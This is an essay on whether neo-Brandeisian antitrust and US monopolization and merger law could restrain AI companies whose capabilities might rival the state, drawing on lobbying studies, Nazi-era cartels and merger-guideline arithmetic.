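Critics complain that the neo-Brandeisian view gives courts no clear test. Bork said that if political concerns count, there is no obvious place to stop breaking companies up until only tiny ones are left. Pitofsky answered that politics should influence the design of general rules and then mostly stay out of individual cases. For example, courts could block mergers at a slightly lower market share than economics alone would suggest, and companies could still look up the threshold. He also mentioned using political concerns as a tie-breaker in close cases, but worried this would be unfair to the companies involved.

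Pitofsky also denied that the economic alternative was precise. If the sixth and eighth largest of ten companies merge, the market loses a competitor, but the new company may be better able to challenge the leaders. He thought no economist could reliably say which effect would be larger. Herbert Hovenkamp (2023), who supports an economic approach, writes that Bork's use of "consumer welfare" for conduct that raised prices has confused the debate ever since. Katz (2020), in *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, argues that courts could take account of politics coherently and predictably. He adds that some founders of the Chicago School, the group of economists and lawyers to which Bork belonged, viewed antitrust's political side differently from their successors.

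Pitofsky's reply works when something measurable, such as market share, is a decent guide to political danger. It works less well for Version A, whose market share is modest. A clear rule for Version A would have to limit what its best AI system can do, and no court could derive that limit from a merger statute.

Another worry is political abuse. Herbert Hovenkamp warned in 2018 that politics could force enforcement "off the rails". Khan replies that judges already made a political choice when they adopted Bork's version of history, and that voters had less say in it than they would in an agency's rules. This is a fair criticism of the courts, but it doesn't make officials any more trustworthy. Meador shows the problem at the end of his own paper, where he complains that concentrated economic powers "increasingly declare open war on the moral values" underlying the republic. If he could also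 sue over political power, companies would have reason to fear that he had targeted them for their opinions.

General rules offer some protection, because an official can't easily adjust a merger threshold to punish one company. But the protection is weaker when a rule covers few companies. A rule about the most capable AI systems would cover only a handful of developers, and whoever wrote it would know which ones.

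The remaining objection is the economic cost of neo-Brandeisian reforms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, a reply to Khan from a free-market advocacy group, argues that Amazon's pricing and expansion into other businesses helped consumers, and that her reforms would do harm. Neo-Brandeisians can point to *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Supreme Court said Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" in return for decentralization. They also doubt that the cost would be high. Khan cites research on 53 transactions, over three-quarters of which led to price increases with no offsetting benefit.

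But there is a choice to make when two of four leading AI companies can prove that their merger would benefit customers. A neo-Brandeisian has a reason to block the merger and keep four companies, but customers would then lose that benefit. Pitofsky might allow it, since he wrote that serious people had never wanted political concerns to outweigh large and lasting economies of scale. Those economies could be large in AI because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. Anyone who still wants to block the merger should say how much they value keeping a fourth company.

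### Do these writers have military power in view?

Khan and Wu write about dependence on dominant companies, private rule-making and the loss of self-government. Neo-Brandeisians mostly don't discuss force, but Meador does, in reply to people who say that companies can't threaten liberty because only the state can use force. He accepts that companies don't have armies, but says this is "cold comfort" when a company can cut someone off from commerce, speech and a bank account. He also quotes Adam Smith's comparison of monopolies to "an overgrown standing army", but Smith's monopolists intimidated Parliament with their wealth, their numbers and their abuse of opponents.

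War comes up most directly in the debates of 1949 and 1950. According to the report that Celler read out, concentrated industry "readily enables a war-minded government to mobilize for hostilities". The danger there is that a government can easily direct a few large companies to serve its war. This is a reasonable worry about AI too, because in Version C's world a government that wanted to misuse military AI would have to win over or coerce only one supplier. But it is close to the opposite of Cotra's worry that a company's AI could overpower the state.

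President Franklin Roosevelt came closer to her worry in a 1938 message to Congress on concentrated economic power. He said that democracy is not safe if private power grows stronger than the "democratic state itself", and he called that fascism. Taken literally, this describes Version A after it has used its in-house model to develop weapons that the armed forces can't match.

Even so, a neo-Brandeisian enforcer might not notice Version A in time. She would look for a concentrated market, a bottleneck, a conflict of interest or an attack on rivals. She would find none of these, because Version A has strong competitors and doesn't sell its model, so no other business depends on it. Roosevelt, Kefauver and Pitofsky all expected a company to gain economic power before it threatened the government, so enforcers would have something to see. Version A might be able to threaten the government without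 ever dominating a market.

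## Does economic concentration turn into political power?

Neo-Brandeisians expect a company that dominates its market to gain influence over the government as well, in which case breaking up monopolies protects democracy. But if they are wrong, adding political goals to antitrust could leave buyers worse off and achieve little. Most of the systematic evidence comes from American lobbying records, and it is mixed.

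### What happens to lobbying after a merger

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied mergers between listed US companies from 1999 to 2017. A merged company will usually lobby more than either of its parts did because it is bigger. To account for this, they added up the spending of companies that would later merge and treated the total as one "composite firm" from the start. If two companies each spent $100,000 before merging and the new company spends $200,000, the composite's spending has not changed. They also adjusted for revenue. About 15,000 companies were grouped into some 12,000 composites, a tenth of which included a merger between listed companies.

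A company that expects trouble in Washington might both buy a competitor and hire lobbyists, which would make the merger look like the cause of the lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues used two methods to address this problem. The first compares spending before and after each merger, allowing for industry trends and each company's habits in election years. The second relies on mergers coming in industry-wide waves. They used the waves in the industries where each composite earned its revenue to predict how many mergers it would go through, then estimated the effect on lobbying from that predicted number alone.

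| Average effect of a merger | Before-and-after comparison | Merger-wave method |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, per year | about $140,000 more | about $300,000 more |
| Donations by the company's political action committee (PAC), per year | about $8,000 more | about $20,000 more |
| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 percentage points higher | about 7 percentage points higher |

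The lobbying increases equal roughly 15% to 35% of what merging companies typically spent on lobbying. The results for donations are weaker and not always statistically significant. The effect on in-house lobbying teams may matter more than the dollar amounts suggest. Only 8% of companies lobbied at the start of the period, but a company that set up a team went on to lobby in 87% of the remaining half-years. Lobbying rose most after mergers between companies in the same industry. For merging companies whose combined revenue was below the median, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

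Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which competition reduces what companies gain from lobbying. Suppose two companies make the same product for $1 a unit, and the price is $11 minus the number of units they sell together. A regulator can do them a favour, such as a tariff on imports, that adds R dollars to what buyers will pay per unit. The favour costs the regulator R²/2, which the companies have to cover through lobbying. While they compete, each extra dollar of R raises their profit per unit by only 33 cents, because both respond by producing more and the price falls. In the model, they get a favour of $8 a unit and spend $32 on lobbying. If they merge, they restrict output and the gain rises to 50 cents, so they get a favour of $10 a unit and spend $50.

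The model assumes that both companies want the same favour. If a market leader lobbies for a rule and its challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them could reduce lobbying spending because nobody would be left to argue the other side, and the public would be no better off.

Cowgill and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive", and the 2024 version had not been peer reviewed. They measured spending, not whether it changed any policy. The merger-wave method also assumes that whatever sets off a wave doesn't affect lobbying directly, although new regulation is a known cause of waves and also gives companies a reason to lobby. But the before-and-after results held up when they controlled for anything that affected a whole industry in the same half-year. They also found little sign that companies had increased lobbying beforehand to get their mergers approved.

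### A study that points the other way

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, used nearly a million lobbying records to test whether economic concentration produces concentrated political power. They compared whole sectors over the same years and found no sign that lobbying was more concentrated in sectors where a few companies make most of the sales. In some versions of the analysis, it was less concentrated. Concentrated sectors also didn't spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest corporate lobbyists.

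A technology company's lobbying spending depends heavily on its willingness to lobby, not just its wealth. Google spent nothing on federal lobbying before 2003, but by 2011 it spent more than any of the other five large technology companies in the study. Apple was often the richest of the six but spent less than all of them except Twitter.

These results are less damaging to the neo-Brandeisian view than they seem. The sectors are extremely broad. "Information", for example, covers far more than any market in which companies compete. Eight of the 20 sectors, including manufacturing and retail, dropped out for lack of data, and the concentration figures came from a census taken every five years. A study of this kind could easily miss what happens when two direct competitors merge.

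The two studies disagree on one point. McCarty and Shahshahani found that lobbying grows more slowly than revenue, which would imply that two equal companies spend less after merging than they did separately. Cowgill and colleagues found that merged companies spend more, which fits their explanation that the loss of competition drives the increase. Mergers between large competitors probably raise lobbying somewhat, but market concentration is unlikely to be the main thing that determines who has influence in Washington.

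Both studies may also be measuring the wrong kind of influence. The Sling points out that wealthy people and companies can fund academic research, bring lawsuits or make large political donations, little of which appears in lobbying records. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections...* adds that merged companies might become better at these other kinds of influence.

### How political influence can protect a market position

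The economist Luigi Zingales gave the neo-Brandeisian worry a more precise form in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). He argues that companies help write the rules of the market, whereas standard economic theory assumes they take those rules as given. In his account, a company with more market power is more able to influence the rules, because it has profits to spend, and has more need to, because it could lose those profits if the government let competitors in. He calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to control Florence, because companies use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money.

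Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, model this circle mathematically, with a policymaker who can protect the leading company from competition. In the model, market power leads to political power, which leads to more market power, but only up to a point. If the company gets too far ahead, its interests diverge from the policymaker's. One interpretation is that a company pays for protection because it fears its competitors. Once it no longer fears them, it has little reason to keep paying, so a policymaker who wants its support would prefer it to stay somewhat vulnerable.

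Callander and colleagues show that this conflict can make the market less efficient, both today and in the future, because the policymaker wants whatever amount of competition keeps the company supporting her, whether or not that helps buyers.

Governments can also start this cycle by favoring allied businesses. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, describes how a governing party with few checks on its power gave its allies regulatory privileges. Markets became more concentrated, and dominant companies in farming, construction and finance could raise prices. Institutional restraints slowed the same process in Czechia. The study calls its evidence suggestive. An antitrust agency under that kind of government would probably contribute to the favoritism.

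### Big business in Nazi Germany and imperial Japan

Wu makes a milder claim than the supporters of the 1950 merger law, who said that monopolies had brought Hitler to power. He accepts that the Great Depression, antisemitism, fear of communism and weak institutions all contributed to Hitler's rise, but says that extreme economic concentration creates "conditions ripe for dictatorship". In a rebuttal from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the economist Tyler Cowen says that one of Wu's sources, a book on the chemical company I.G. Farben, shows how the company profited from Nazi war aims, not how concentration brings such a regime to power.

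The historian Henry Ashby Turner had already challenged the older claim in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). He found that before 1933 most big industrialists who made political donations gave mainly to the Nazis' rivals, and that the Nazi party relied heavily on its own members for funds.

The evidence that concentration helped Hitler is much stronger for the period after he became chancellor in January 1933. *Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane, 2020) describes a "Faustian bargain" in which large companies gained monopoly profits in return for supporting the regime. The government made cartel membership compulsory in 1933 and used the cartels to control industry. According to Crane, the US War Department thought the Nazis would have been "helpless" without the big companies' administrative structure. Hitler's hold over the army and the churches was less secure than his hold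 over industry.

Crane's main example is I.G. Farben, formed in 1925 by a merger of Germany's leading chemical companies. It gave 400,000 marks to the Nazis and their allies after Hitler met industrialists in February 1933, supplied the synthetic fuel and rubber that Germany needed for war, and used slave labour to build a plant at Auschwitz. Its agreement on synthetic rubber with the American company Standard Oil became part of a US antitrust case in 1942.

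After the war, the Allies seized I.G. Farben and broke it up, creating successors that included BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. They wanted to stop Germany from rearming, but the American officials in charge of breaking up cartels also had a political aim. Crane's *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* recounts that their mission statement directed them to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". I.G. Farben was their only major success before the programme closed in 1949. American generals protected many of the other companies targeted.

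The US occupation of Japan had a similar programme for the zaibatsu, family-controlled groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that each owned banks, mines, factories and trading companies. Corwin Edwards, an economist who led an official American mission on the subject in 1946, thought that the zaibatsu's control of the economy had kept wages low and home markets small, which encouraged Japan to expand abroad, and had held back a middle class that might have opposed the military. He did not mainly blame the families themselves for the war. The occupation dissolved the family holding companies. It then listed 325 companies for possible breakup under a 1947 law, but split up fewer than 20 as American priorities shifted to rebuilding Japan to counter communism.

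Germany is therefore better evidence that concentrated industry helps a dictator rule than that it puts him in power. It is also weak evidence for changing the goals of American antitrust. *Fascism and Monopoly* concludes that most of the conduct by which German industry became concentrated before Hitler would be illegal under current antitrust principles. I.G. Farben resembled Version B, which bought its rivals, and an enforcer could challenge a merger like that by predicting higher prices, without having to predict a dictatorship.

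### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies began spending heavily on politics without any big merger between them. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to its disclosure filings. That rise is several times the average effect Cowgill and colleagues found for a merger.

Election spending is much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs candidates who favour light AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Lobbying records would not show any of this money, so The Sling's complaint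 about them applies strongly to AI.

Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future were spending money to promote opposite policies. That is reassuring for now, because a politician who offends one side can look to the other for support. If one AI company bought its main opponents, it might get its way more often even if total political spending fell. An enforcer worried about this would have to challenge the purchase, because antitrust law mostly does not restrict lobbying.

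### Influence through money and leverage through capability

An AI company could gain power over a government through money or through the capability of its systems. It can use money to hire lobbyists, fund candidates or pay for research that supports its case. But it still needs officials to agree to what it wants, and they can refuse. Opponents can also spend their own money, and voters can remove politicians who give in. Concentration plausibly makes it easier to gain power through money, and the studies of lobbying are evidence about how much easier.

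A company whose power comes from its capabilities may not need anyone's agreement. Neither Version A's cyberattack nor Version C's threat to the defence minister would require any lobbying, so lobbying records wouldn't show whether either company was dangerous.

Some uses of AI fall in between. If Version A's model works out what would persuade a particular senator, the company still needs her vote but may win it while spending very little. Spending would then be a poor measure of influence even within ordinary politics.

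In Callander, Foarta and Sugaya's model, a company that gets too far ahead loses some of its political influence. But if a company with a large AI capability lead can attack the state or withhold defences from it, the company's independence from the policymaker makes it dangerous. The model leaves out this danger because its company can only compete in a market and seek favours.

The closest historical evidence concerns a government's dependence on a supplier, and it offers some reassurance about Version C. Germany could hardly have fought a long war without I.G. Farben's fuel and rubber, yet the company served the government and did not control it. The state had police, courts and an army, and could have seized the factories. In Version C, a government might likewise seize the company's AI system if its own staff could run it without the company's help.

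This is less reassuring about Version A. A chemical works cannot help its owner resist the police, but an AI system that is better at cyberattack and weapons design than anything the state has might do so. No company has yet been in that position, so the case for acting against Version A has to rest on forecasts of what its system could do and, if the company allows them, tests of that system.

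## Could a US monopolization or merger case be brought against such a firm?

An enforcer who believed a forecast of that kind would still have to accuse the company of breaking a law. The obvious candidates are monopolization, under section 2 of the Sherman Act, and an unlawful merger, under section 7 of the Clayton Act. In *Grinnell* (1966), a case about a group of companies with 87% of a market for burglar and fire alarm services, the Supreme Court held that monopolization has two elements. The company must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". If either element is missing, the monopolization claim fails, even if the judge thinks the company is dangerous.

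### Which market is the firm in?

A relevant market is the set of products and places within which a court measures a company's power. Courts mostly define it by what buyers would accept as a substitute. In *du Pont* (1956), the chemical company du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, and the government accused it of monopolizing cellophane. The Supreme Court thought buyers could reasonably use waxed paper, foil or other wrappings instead, so it treated all flexible packaging as the market. Du Pont won because its share of that market was less than 20%.

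Economists have criticized this reasoning ever since. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price almost any monopolist seems to have close substitutes. But this criticism wouldn't help a case against Version A, because its customers can switch to rivals of similar quality even at competitive prices, and a court would surely put those rivals in the same market.

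Version C, the armed forces' sole supplier, might be in a much narrower market. Courts accept narrow markets when some customers have distinct needs. According to Mondaq's *Henkel/Liquid Nails* (2026), a New York federal court stopped Henkel, which makes Loctite, from buying the rival adhesive brand Liquid Nails in August 2026. The FTC had proposed a market limited to construction adhesive cartridges sold through US retailers. The court accepted that market, partly because both companies had long planned for retail separately from the professional trade. An enforcer could likewise propose a market for AI systems that the military has cleared for planning and network defence, and look in Version C's files for separate military prices, contracts and sales teams.

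Version A's in-house model is harder to assign to a market, because nobody buys it and so no buyer could switch to a substitute. Lawyers often test a proposed market by asking whether a single company selling everything in it could profitably raise the price by about 5%, but the in-house model has no price to raise.

The enforcer's best reply comes from *Alcoa* (1945), because Judge Hand counted the aluminium ingot that Alcoa made into its own products as well as the ingot it sold. He reasoned that those products reduced other manufacturers' demand for ingot. The trial judge had left out the ingot Alcoa used itself and included recycled aluminium, which gave the company about 33% of the market. Adding Alcoa's own use raised the share to about 64%, and Hand raised it to over 90% by also excluding recycled aluminium.

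By Hand's reasoning, a court might count Version A's in-house model toward the company's market share when the company uses it to write software for sale, since the buyers might otherwise have paid a rival's AI to write it. Dangerous uses, such as planning a cyberattack, would add nothing to that share because they take no sales from rivals.

### How large a share makes a monopoly?

In *du Pont*, the Supreme Court defined monopoly power as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". Most plaintiffs prove it through market share. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alcoa* that a share over 90% was enough, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly not enough. Courts don't treat these figures as a fixed rule, but they rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half its market. The judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had monopolized internet search put its share at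 almost 90%.

Version A has a 30% share, so a monopolization case against it would probably fail here. Courts look for power that comes from a company's position in its market, such as customers who have nowhere else to go. An enforcer could argue that if Version A's model can disable a rival's data centres, the company literally has the power to exclude competition, whatever its share. But that reading would also cover anyone able to destroy a rival's property.

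Suppose Version B, which bought small rivals and signed exclusive deals for computing power, has 35% of the market and its three remaining rivals have 30%, 20% and 15%. It isn't a monopolist yet either, though it could become one if those deals leave its rivals unable to train good models.

Version C is the only seller in its narrow market. It could argue that the armed forces are a large enough customer to protect themselves. The companies in the Henkel case made this argument about national retail chains and lost. A buyer for one chain, Menards, testified that retailers wouldn't "have a lot of recourse" after a price increase, and the armed forces would have even less.

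### A better product or a blocked rival

Version A's hiring and research ideas are about as close to "superior product" and "business acumen" as a company can get. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court added that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful. Justice Scalia called this "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of such prices encourages companies to take risks and innovate. So even if Version A's share rose to 90% because everybody preferred its products, the enforcer would have no case without exclusionary conduct, which means shutting out rivals by means other than a better or cheaper product.

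The precedent that most helps an enforcer is again *Alcoa*. Hand condemned the company largely because it kept expanding ahead of demand, so newcomers never had a chance to serve new customers. An enforcer could argue that Version A does the same by using AI research to produce more AI research. But judges have mostly backed away from this part of *Alcoa*. In *Berkey Photo* (1979), the same court held that Kodak, despite its film monopoly, had no duty to tell competitors about a new camera and film before launching them.

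She could also attack Version A's decision to withhold its best model. Lawyers call this a refusal to deal, and it is usually legal. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which Alex Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas pulled out of a joint pass with the fourth, then refused to sell it lift tickets or accept vouchers worth the tickets' full cash value. The Supreme Court thought the jury could have concluded that the company gave up short-term profit to weaken a smaller competitor.

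As Slawson explains, the judge in the FTC's case against Facebook drew a three-part test from *Aspen Skiing* and later decisions. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with the rival, it must already sell the product to similar customers, and its refusal must make sense only as a way of harming competition. An unsold model fails the second part by definition. *Trinko* supports the same conclusion. Verizon's competitors wanted better access to parts of its telephone network, and the Court distinguished *Aspen Skiing* partly because those services "exist only deep within the bowels of Verizon". Version A's best model is similarly kept inside the firm.

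Version B's legal position is much weaker. In the Microsoft case of 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington set out the usual order of proof: the plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed competition, the company offers a legitimate reason for it, and the plaintiff can answer that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it. Version B's contracts bar data-centre operators from serving its competitors. Courts usually require exclusive contracts challenged under section 1 to close off at least 40% or 50% of the market, but the Microsoft court said that less might be enough against a monopolist. Version B would probably reply that operators won't build data centres without a guaranteed customer. That would justify a long contract, but not a ban on selling spare capacity to anyone else.

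The result might be different if Version B owned the data centres and stopped renting them to rivals. Slawson considers a cloud company that cuts off AI competitors and gives the computing power to its own AI division. If its model improves a lot, the company has an obvious legitimate reason for the refusal. He worries that even a tiny improvement might be enough, because the Facebook judge would excuse a refusal that had any conceivable purpose besides harming competitors. A company that can afford to own its computing power therefore has more legal freedom to keep competitors from getting enough than one that has to tie up computing power owned by others.

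In Version C, the strength of a case depends on what the company demands. If it tells the defence minister that it won't renew the contract unless the armed forces stop testing a competitor's system, it is using monopoly power to keep a rival out, and an enforcer would have a good case. If it demands that the government drop a bill, it may coerce the state just as effectively, but no rival is worse off. Rivals may even gain, because the threat gives the armed forces a strong reason to find another supplier.

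### Attempted monopolization

Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolize, which might help an enforcer who wants to act before a company dominates its market. In *Spectrum Sports* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof of anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. Judges usually estimate that probability from the company's current market share. In 1992, one federal appeals court advised judges to presume against a claim when the share is below 30%, usually reject it between 30% and 50%, and allow it above 50% if the plaintiff proves the other elements.

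Version B could lose such a case with a 35% market share if there were good evidence that its rivals would soon run out of computing power. An enforcer could use forecasts of AI progress to explain why that share understated the danger. Forecasts alone wouldn't help the enforcer against Version A, because even if a judge were convinced that it was about to dominate everything, the claim would fail for lack of anticompetitive conduct.

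That would change if Version A used its in-house model to attack its competitors. In *Conwood* (2002), an appeals court upheld a $1.05 billion award against United States Tobacco, whose salespeople had removed and destroyed a rival's display racks in shops. Breaking into a rival laboratory and corrupting its training runs would be similar conduct. Section 2 can therefore cover some cyberattacks, but only those on competitors. An attack on the defence ministry's network would be a serious crime but probably not monopolization.

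### Mergers and the concentration index

Merger law is more useful to an enforcer, since she only has to show that a deal may substantially lessen competition. She usually starts with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. It ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny companies to 10,000 for a monopoly. If Version B, with 35%, bought the rival that has 15%, the index would rise by 1,050 points.

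| Company | Share | Squared before | Squared after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 35%, then 50% | 1,225 | 2,500 |
| Largest rival | 30% | 900 | 900 |
| Second rival | 20% | 400 | 400 |
| Third rival | 15%, then sold | 225 | 0 |
| Index | | 2,750 | 3,800 |

The index rises by 1,050, twice the product of the two shares (2 × 35 × 15). The Department of Justice and the FTC presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024). The 30% presumption also requires a rise of more than 100, according to Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ*. Version B's purchase easily meets the conditions for both presumptions. It would also have met the stricter condition in the 2010 guidelines, an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200.

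Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman of the FTC, kept the Biden administration's 2023 merger guidelines, though many lawyers had expected the new administration to scrap them. In *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025) told his staff that no business can plan around guidelines that are "one election away from rescission". Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats the 2023 guidelines as current in its review of the third quarter of 2026.

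Guidelines don't bind judges, however. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) finds that courts have cited the 2023 edition mostly for points already in earlier editions. *Philadelphia National Bank*, the 1963 decision behind the 30% figure, concerned a merger that would have raised the index by roughly 600, so it is a solid precedent against Version B's purchase but a weak one against a deal that raises the index by just over 100. A company can also rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that new competitors will soon enter the market.

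Small purchases are a bigger problem. If Version B bought a company with 1% of the market, the index would rise by only 70. It could buy fifteen such companies and go from 35% to 50% without any single purchase raising the index by more than 100. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. They help less with a start-up that has brilliant researchers and no sales, because buying it doesn't change the index.

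An enforcer can still challenge that kind of purchase by arguing that it removes a future competitor. A medical case shows how far an enforcer can go when nobody sells the products yet. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart-valve device, for a price just below the level that required it to notify the government. The next day it agreed to buy JenaValve, the only other company with such a device in US clinical trials. If the second purchase had closed, Edwards would have owned both. In November 2026 Edwards and the seller of JC Medical agreed to pay $12 million for failing to notify the government of the first deal, though they denied breaking the law.

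AI companies can also avoid notification by hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the start-up. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that both agencies have signalled interest in new rules for these "acquihires". A deal can be illegal even if nobody had to notify it. But section 7 applies only to acquisitions of shares or assets, and Version B could argue that it bought neither when fifty researchers resigned and joined it.

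Merger law wouldn't apply to the lead Version A already has, because it hasn't bought any companies, but it would restrict future acquisitions. With a 30% market share, Version A would trigger the presumption by buying a company with just 2% of the market, because the index would rise by 120. The Edwards case is a weak precedent for a challenge over the in-house model, because Edwards and its rivals meant to sell their devices to hospitals. Version C would be vulnerable if it had become the sole military supplier by buying its only rival, and an enforcer could sue even years after the purchase.

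### Partnerships and shared owners

Some of the closest ties between AI companies are partnerships rather than full mergers. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined three. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The investors received equity, shares of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted, exercise some control or receive exclusive treatment. The developers got cheaper computing power but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

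FTC staff thought the deals might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers. They also thought the deals might give the investors confidential information that they could use in competing products. They did not assess whether any of this was illegal. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to these predictions. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) tells readers to skip the section containing them or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson was right that three partnerships are too few to support a forecast for the whole industry. But the contract terms come from the companies' own documents, and an enforcer wouldn't need an industry forecast to challenge one contract.

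A minority stake in a rival can weaken competition even if the owner never gives the rival orders. Suppose Version B owns 27% of a rival. Whenever it wins a customer who would have brought that rival $100 of profit, it loses $27 through its stake, so it has less reason to compete for the customer. It might also learn the rival's plans or influence its board.

Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that the 2023 guidelines on partial ownership cover exactly this kind of holding. He cites emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In one, Microsoft's chief technology officer said his "worst case scenario" was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon's cloud and produce a big innovation there. Sharma reads this as evidence that Microsoft invested to protect its cloud business. The email could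 equally reflect an ordinary wish to keep a valuable customer, and a court would want to know what Microsoft did with its influence.

A good precedent for such a case is the Supreme Court's 1957 ruling that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors violated section 7 of the Clayton Act, because the stake had helped du Pont win General Motors' orders for paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares some thirty years before the government sued. Section 7 exempts shares that a company holds purely as an investment, but an investor with exclusive rights and a say over the board would struggle to claim that exemption. Section 8 bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

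These rules could matter a good deal for political power, because a government that counts four suppliers of frontier AI may have only three independent ones if one supplier owns a large part of another. Enforcers can also look up shared ownership, unlike the abilities of a secret model.

### When the conduct is lobbying

Even a proven monopolist can lobby the government without violating antitrust law, including for measures meant to harm its competitors. This protection is called the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers and hired a publicity firm to plant material that seemed to come from independent groups. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that the Sherman Act didn't cover it. In *Pennington* (1965), it also protected lobbying by a miners' union and large coal companies, which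 had asked the Secretary of Labor for a wage rule that smaller mines couldn't afford.

The doctrine protects much of what people fear from Version A. If the company's model designs a campaign to win over the Senate, the company can run it without antitrust liability, probably even if it is misleading. The company can also lobby for a licensing system that only the largest AI companies could afford. The doctrine doesn't protect shams, in which a company uses the government process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to delay the rival's permit. This exception doesn't cover a company that actually wants the law it is lobbying for.

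Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask Washington for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. Under *Noerr*, the companies may lobby together for both, but an agreement to limit development wouldn't be protected if they made it before getting an exemption.

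*Noerr* doesn't protect cyberattacks on a ministry, because they aren't petitions. Version C's threat to the defence minister is a closer case. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Although they wanted something from the government, the Court treated the refusal as an ordinary boycott because they were withholding their services to get it. The company in Version C is also withholding a service, so it might well lose the protection of *Noerr*. But the enforcer could still have no violation to charge, because the lawyers had broken section 1 by agreeing with one another, while the company acts alone, and a threat that excludes no rival isn't monopolization.

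### Can a remark about democracy fill the gap?

*Alcoa* and *Northern Pacific* both contain passages about the social and political value of dispersed economic power. Those passages help explain why Congress passed the Sherman Act, but they don't change the elements of an offence, which a plaintiff has to prove. An enforcer who can't prove market share and bad conduct in a case against Version A therefore can't rely on the passages instead.

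The argument that Congress's purpose could justify relaxing the market requirement is stronger than it first sounds. Congress left judges to define the elements of monopolization, so they can revise the ones they set out in *Grinnell*. Courts have also used purpose before to reduce what an enforcer must prove. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's fear of rising concentration when it let the government presume harm from market shares, without detailed proof of the merger's likely effects. If Congress also feared private power over government, a court could in principle presume harm when a company gains the means to coerce the state. In 1890 a company couldn't have gained such means without dominating an industry, which helps explain why the old cases require a market.

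But the Court in *Philadelphia National Bank* only changed how the government could prove harm to competition; the government still had to prove it. In the same opinion, the Court said that a merger could not be saved by being beneficial on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". If judges can't consider social benefits, they can hardly consider social harms. The famous passages also come from cases in which the government had proved ordinary violations, so neither court had to decide how to treat a politically dangerous company that had committed none.

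Version A's lawyers also could not say when its lead became illegal, which matters more because monopolization is a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Courts have recently been reluctant to stretch the elements of an antitrust claim. In a suit described in Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), Michigan accused four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed the case, finding that most of the harms, including higher insurance premiums and falling property values, were too indirect to count as antitrust injuries. The ruling is a bigger obstacle for states and private plaintiffs than for the federal government, which doesn't have to prove an injury of its own to get a court order. Stucke and Ezrachi, who want tougher enforcement, also see limits to antitrust. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*,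 they warn that a few companies may dominate AI, but they say the risks of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks "extend far beyond antitrust".

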